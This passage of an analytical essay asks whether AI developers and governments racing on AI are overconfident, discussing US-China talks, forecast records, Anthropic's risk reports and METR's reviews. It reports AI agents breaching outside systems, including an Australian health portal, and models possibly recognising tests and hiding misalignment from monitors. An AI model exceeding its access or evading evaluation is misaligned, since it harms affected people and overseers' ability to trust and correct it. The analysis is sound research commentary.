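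Kaplan objects to the measure used in the proposal, and companies could choose another. The proposal's larger attraction is that a developer could learn it was wrong from a failed test instead of a disaster. A company that promised adequate safeguards by a certain limit, and couldn't show them when it got there, would be visibly wrong. This depends on who decides what "adequate" means, because if each company judges its own safeguards, the most confident company will pass first.

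### Talks between Washington and Beijing

A long pause would probably have to include Chinese companies. The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI, but they haven't agreed to slow it down. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would work out how to keep the most powerful models away from non-state groups. He also said China wanted to talk about guardrails because the US was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

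When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two sides agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel to warn each other about serious incidents. The US had left chip export controls out of its proposal for the channel, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The governments didn't settle on a name. The White House said both had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) announces an "AI Dialogue".

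Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). After the meeting, he said the two leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), includes Xi's statement that AI must always remain under human control but doesn't mention a military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding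 will work.

The competition continued in the meantime. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. At the talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Earlier in the month, he had told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails but wouldn't let them put America in "a deep second position", according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). In September, China's foreign ministry had dismissed calls to slow frontier models. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

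The military understanding could reduce the risk of an accidental war, but it does little to reduce the risk of losing control of an AI system. A developer could lose control during training, when nobody is making a military decision.

Kahl and Mitre's 2025 recommendation that the two countries share information about AI incidents is more relevant. An army at war would hardly tell the enemy which of its weapons had failed, but rivals may learn from an AI developer's failure about a danger they face too. Sharing this information could therefore correct overconfidence in both countries sooner.

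Nobody has said publicly which incidents would call for a warning. It is also unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government can pass on only what companies have told it or what it has found out itself. Australia is a close American ally, but it did not hear for about three months that an American company's agent had breached Australia's health portal. Unless companies report faster, a warning to Beijing could arrive just as late.

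## Are the people running the AI race in fact overconfident?

People compare AI developers with war leaders partly because, until recently, developers had almost no track record. They now have a short one, and where it covers the claim in question, it should count for more than the comparison because it shows how well the same people made the same kind of judgement.

In Friedman's survey, claims that officials made with 90% confidence were true about 57% of the time. Suppose a listener starts from that rate and gives it as much weight as ten past claims by the developer, an arbitrary choice. If the developer has made five claims with 90% confidence and all five came true, the listener should give the next one about a 71% chance. If it has made 40 and 36 came true, the figure is 83%, and the survey result affects it much less. But the past claims have to be about the right subject, because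 forty good predictions about sales wouldn't show that a developer can tell whether its AI systems are safe.

### How fast AI would improve

Predictions about AI capabilities have the longest record. The rival claim depends on them, because a company that misjudges how fast the field is moving will also misjudge what it takes to be first. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of such predictions and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

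The main exception was company leaders, who were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks listeners should have expected anything they promised within six months to take six to 18 months. The table gives some of the other forecasts he scored. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming.

| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
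| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd was more bullish than most forecasters, and he still didn't expect a FrontierMath score in the nineties until 2030.

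Some groups did better. Epoch AI describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same people were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. A forecast can also predict progress that is too fast on one measure and too slow on another. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described AI reaching superintelligence within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on its numerical measures had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. But the scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

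*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) gives company leaders a worse grade, counting one success among five settled predictions. The failures include predictions by Altman, Musk and Amodei. But the site collects the most attention-getting predictions, and it counts one that comes true a few months late as a failure, just like one that never comes true. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. He was wrong about code worldwide but only somewhat early about Anthropic, where Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code in June 2026.

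The leaders' errors about speed are therefore real but modest. However, these forecasts are mostly about the whole field, while the rival claim is about one company's or country's place in it. A company could predict the industry's growth well and still overrate its own share. That may have happened at OpenAI, although one case doesn't establish a pattern. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), OpenAI's revenue was reportedly $20 billion below its earlier projections in October, even though the two companies together had beaten the superforecasters' estimate.

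A better test would be to ask each leading company how likely it is to have the top model on a named index at the end of 2028. No company publishes such an estimate. Only one company can be top, so if the answers added up to 150%, at least one would have to be too high, and we would know that without waiting for the result.

Good forecasts of progress also don't show good judgement about safety. The superforecasters had excellent records in geopolitics but did badly on AI, so skill at one kind of prediction may not carry over to another. Someone forecasting test scores can extend a public trend and learn within months whether it held, but there is no such trend for forecasting whether people can control a much more capable system. A leader who correctly expects rapid progress should also expect less time to make each new system safe, which is, if anything, a reason to be less confident about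 control.

### An advantage nobody has measured

Nobody seems to have made a claim about the advantage of winning the AI race that is specific enough to test. Rendall and colleagues cite writers who think that reaching superintelligence first could let a state, or even a private group, take over the world. That claim has no date, and "could" is compatible with any outcome. Trump has not said what the winner gets, so his slogan that whoever wins AI wins is true by definition.

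A 2023 survey of AI experts came closer. More than half of the participants thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. That forecast has a number and a time limit, but the five years haven't clearly started. It also covers only the speed of technological progress, which could be very fast without one country keeping the benefits.

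Anthropic claims a different kind of advantage, that of influence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Calvin had criticised Anthropic for saying that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that Anthropic's strategy has always been a "race to the top", in which it raises the standard for everyone by showing that careful development is possible. He said this works far better for a company at the frontier.

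This claim can be roughly checked. Anthropic published its first policy tying safeguards to its models' capabilities in September 2023, when most people considered OpenAI's GPT-4 the best model. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic seems to have had some influence without having the leading model, although governments and outside researchers were also asking for such policies. A proper test would date many safety practices and compare how quickly rivals copied them when Anthropic was ahead and when it was behind.

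### Low risk, for now

The control claim has more detailed evidence behind it, most of it about Anthropic, which publishes long assessments of its own risks. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models to be low as of mid-July. It argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities that they could hide, and that monitoring would probably stop many kinds of harm.

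Anthropic also argued that a model was very unlikely to have an unnoticed, severe misalignment that affected its behaviour everywhere. It based this on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, the way it had trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It thought each of these alone showed only that such a misalignment was "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

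The four kinds of evidence provide less assurance together if they could all fail for the same reason. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a hidden misalignment is 20% before any evidence, and that each kind of evidence would miss it 40% of the time. When all four look reassuring, the chance falls to about 0.6% if they are independent, but only to about 9% if they always fail together. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Such an error could weaken several of its reasons at once.

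The evaluation group METR reviewed this part of the report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the assessment's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

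Anthropic's estimate for July was probably right, but in much the same way that a parent can be right that a toddler won't steal the car without having taught the child anything about honesty. The review shows that Anthropic drew a firmer conclusion than its evidence could support, which is a kind of overconfidence even when the conclusion is true. It doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong about its models.

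This disagreement was not new. In March, METR (2026) had disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how likely Anthropic's alignment assessment was to detect a problem. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported a "very low" rating for the risks of automating AI research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

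METR's October review was fairly light. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic to be a real check, because some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and it works from a research centre that some of those employees share. If he is right, METR is more likely to be too lenient than too harsh, so its criticisms are more trustworthy than its agreement that the risk was low.

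### Safety predictions and what followed

Developers rarely make safety predictions that anyone can score. The researcher Ajeya Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify.

One of the clearest dated claims is in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), which put the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". The estimate covered the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic also applied it to future models within a set scope.

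The absence of a catastrophe so far barely tests the claim. "Very low" might have meant a 0.1% chance of catastrophe in a year, while a critic might have put the chance at 5%. If someone found these two estimates equally credible at the start, a year without catastrophe should make them only about 51% confident that Anthropic's was the better one. The claim also set no deadline for "later".

Smaller claims are easier to check. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August. The later rating covers more capable models, so the change isn't a failed prediction. The same report contains a better example of one. Anthropic had missed an eleven-month gap in the automated filters meant to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It changed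 an earlier risk rating for the worse because that rating had assumed a safeguard that was partly missing.

Calvin's list contains two more cases. After Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking exercises, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a setup error, not evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked that letter back. Anthropic had also committed to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk, but it dropped that commitment in the third version of its safety policy, so the commitment was a poor prediction of its own conduct. Amodei defends dropping it as necessary for flexibility, and he concedes that Anthropic could have handled the letter better.

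All three errors were on the reassuring side, as one would expect of an overconfident developer. But critics look for errors of this kind, and few people publicise a risk that turned out smaller than a company had feared. In one such case, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 because it worried about misuse. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. A fair assessment would need a complete list of developers' predictions, including the warnings that came to nothing.

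### Leaders who say they may fail

One apparent difference from war is that the people running the AI race often admit publicly that it may go badly. Before the Normandy landings in June 1944, General Eisenhower told his troops that he had full confidence in them and would accept nothing less than full victory. He had also written a short note taking the blame if the landings failed, but he kept it in his wallet. AI leaders publish such doubts, as OpenAI's chief scientist did when he warned about scaling at maximum speed.

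In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. As Fudenberg and Koh report, he answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed: "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." He added that it was very hard to get an enforceable agreement for both sides to slow down.

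These answers show that both men think haste is harmful, but not how likely they think failure is. Someone who saw a 95% chance of keeping control at the current pace and a 98% chance at a slower one would also prefer the slower pace. A leader can also admit doubt and still be overconfident, for example by putting the risk of disaster at 10% when the evidence supports 30%.

The simplest reading is that the doubt is honest. Anthropic has published things that a company worried only about its image might have left out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's section headings for the August disclosures include one on training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and one on unrestricted, unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Cotra notes that Anthropic, like OpenAI, has reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety.

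Leaders may also doubt that the industry will keep control of AI while being confident that their own company is safer than its rivals. The argument that "you can't do safety from second place" makes sense only if the company that would otherwise be first is less careful. If the heads of five companies each think theirs is the safest, at least four are wrong. Most drivers consider themselves safer than average, and company heads also have billions of dollars at stake. Such a leader could warn sincerely about AI and still be overconfident in the way that matters most for the control claim, because his reason for racing is that he trusts himself more than his rivals.

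The third reading is public positioning. A company that offers to pause if everyone else pauses gives up little while the others keep going. Expressing worry can also appeal to regulators and safety-minded researchers. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and companies that do so have a legal reason to list whatever might go wrong, because investors can sue over risks that a company hid.

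Amodei answers this suspicion by saying that Anthropic has accepted real commercial losses. His examples include its strict safeguards against biological weapons, its support for California's AI safety law SB 53, the delayed release of its Mythos model, and its refusal to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz accepts that such decisions were costly but thinks other considerations forced several of them. Calvin points instead to deals for $500 billion of computing power and to heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing AI twice as fast as last year.

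The costly choices suggest that what Anthropic's leaders say isn't only positioning, but they don't show whether the leaders doubt themselves or only their rivals. A company that considered itself the safest would also make such choices to stay trusted. The spending doesn't settle much either, since a leader with honest doubts might buy the same chips if he expected rivals to continue. A leader can also have honest doubts, think his company is safer than the others, and know that saying so helps it, all at once.

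Private estimates would be more informative than either list. Before anyone runs a particular safety test, an evaluator could ask senior staff at each company how likely their own next model and their rivals' next models are to fail it. If their doubt is honest, their private answers should roughly match what they say in public. If they overrate their own caution, each company's staff will predict fewer failures for their own model than the test finds. If their public statements are strategic, their private answers will differ from them, possibly in either direction.

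Outside evaluators may soon be able to investigate whether the people running the AI race are overconfident. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR was getting access similar to an employee's, partly to close the gap between the company's understanding of its systems and that of evaluators. The first results show that much of what evaluators learn will stay hidden from everyone else. METR could freely give its highest-level conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR did disclose that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret much of this evidence, so at least some of the doubt inside Anthropic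 is genuine.

Hassabis and Amodei could also put their Davos answers in writing. Each company could sign a commitment to pause that took effect only once named rivals had also signed and let inspectors in. Signing would place almost no limits on a company while its rivals refused, so a leader who meant what he said would have little reason not to sign. A refusal would still be hard to interpret, because a company's lawyers might object even if its head was sincere. Competition law in many countries restricts agreements between rivals to limit output.
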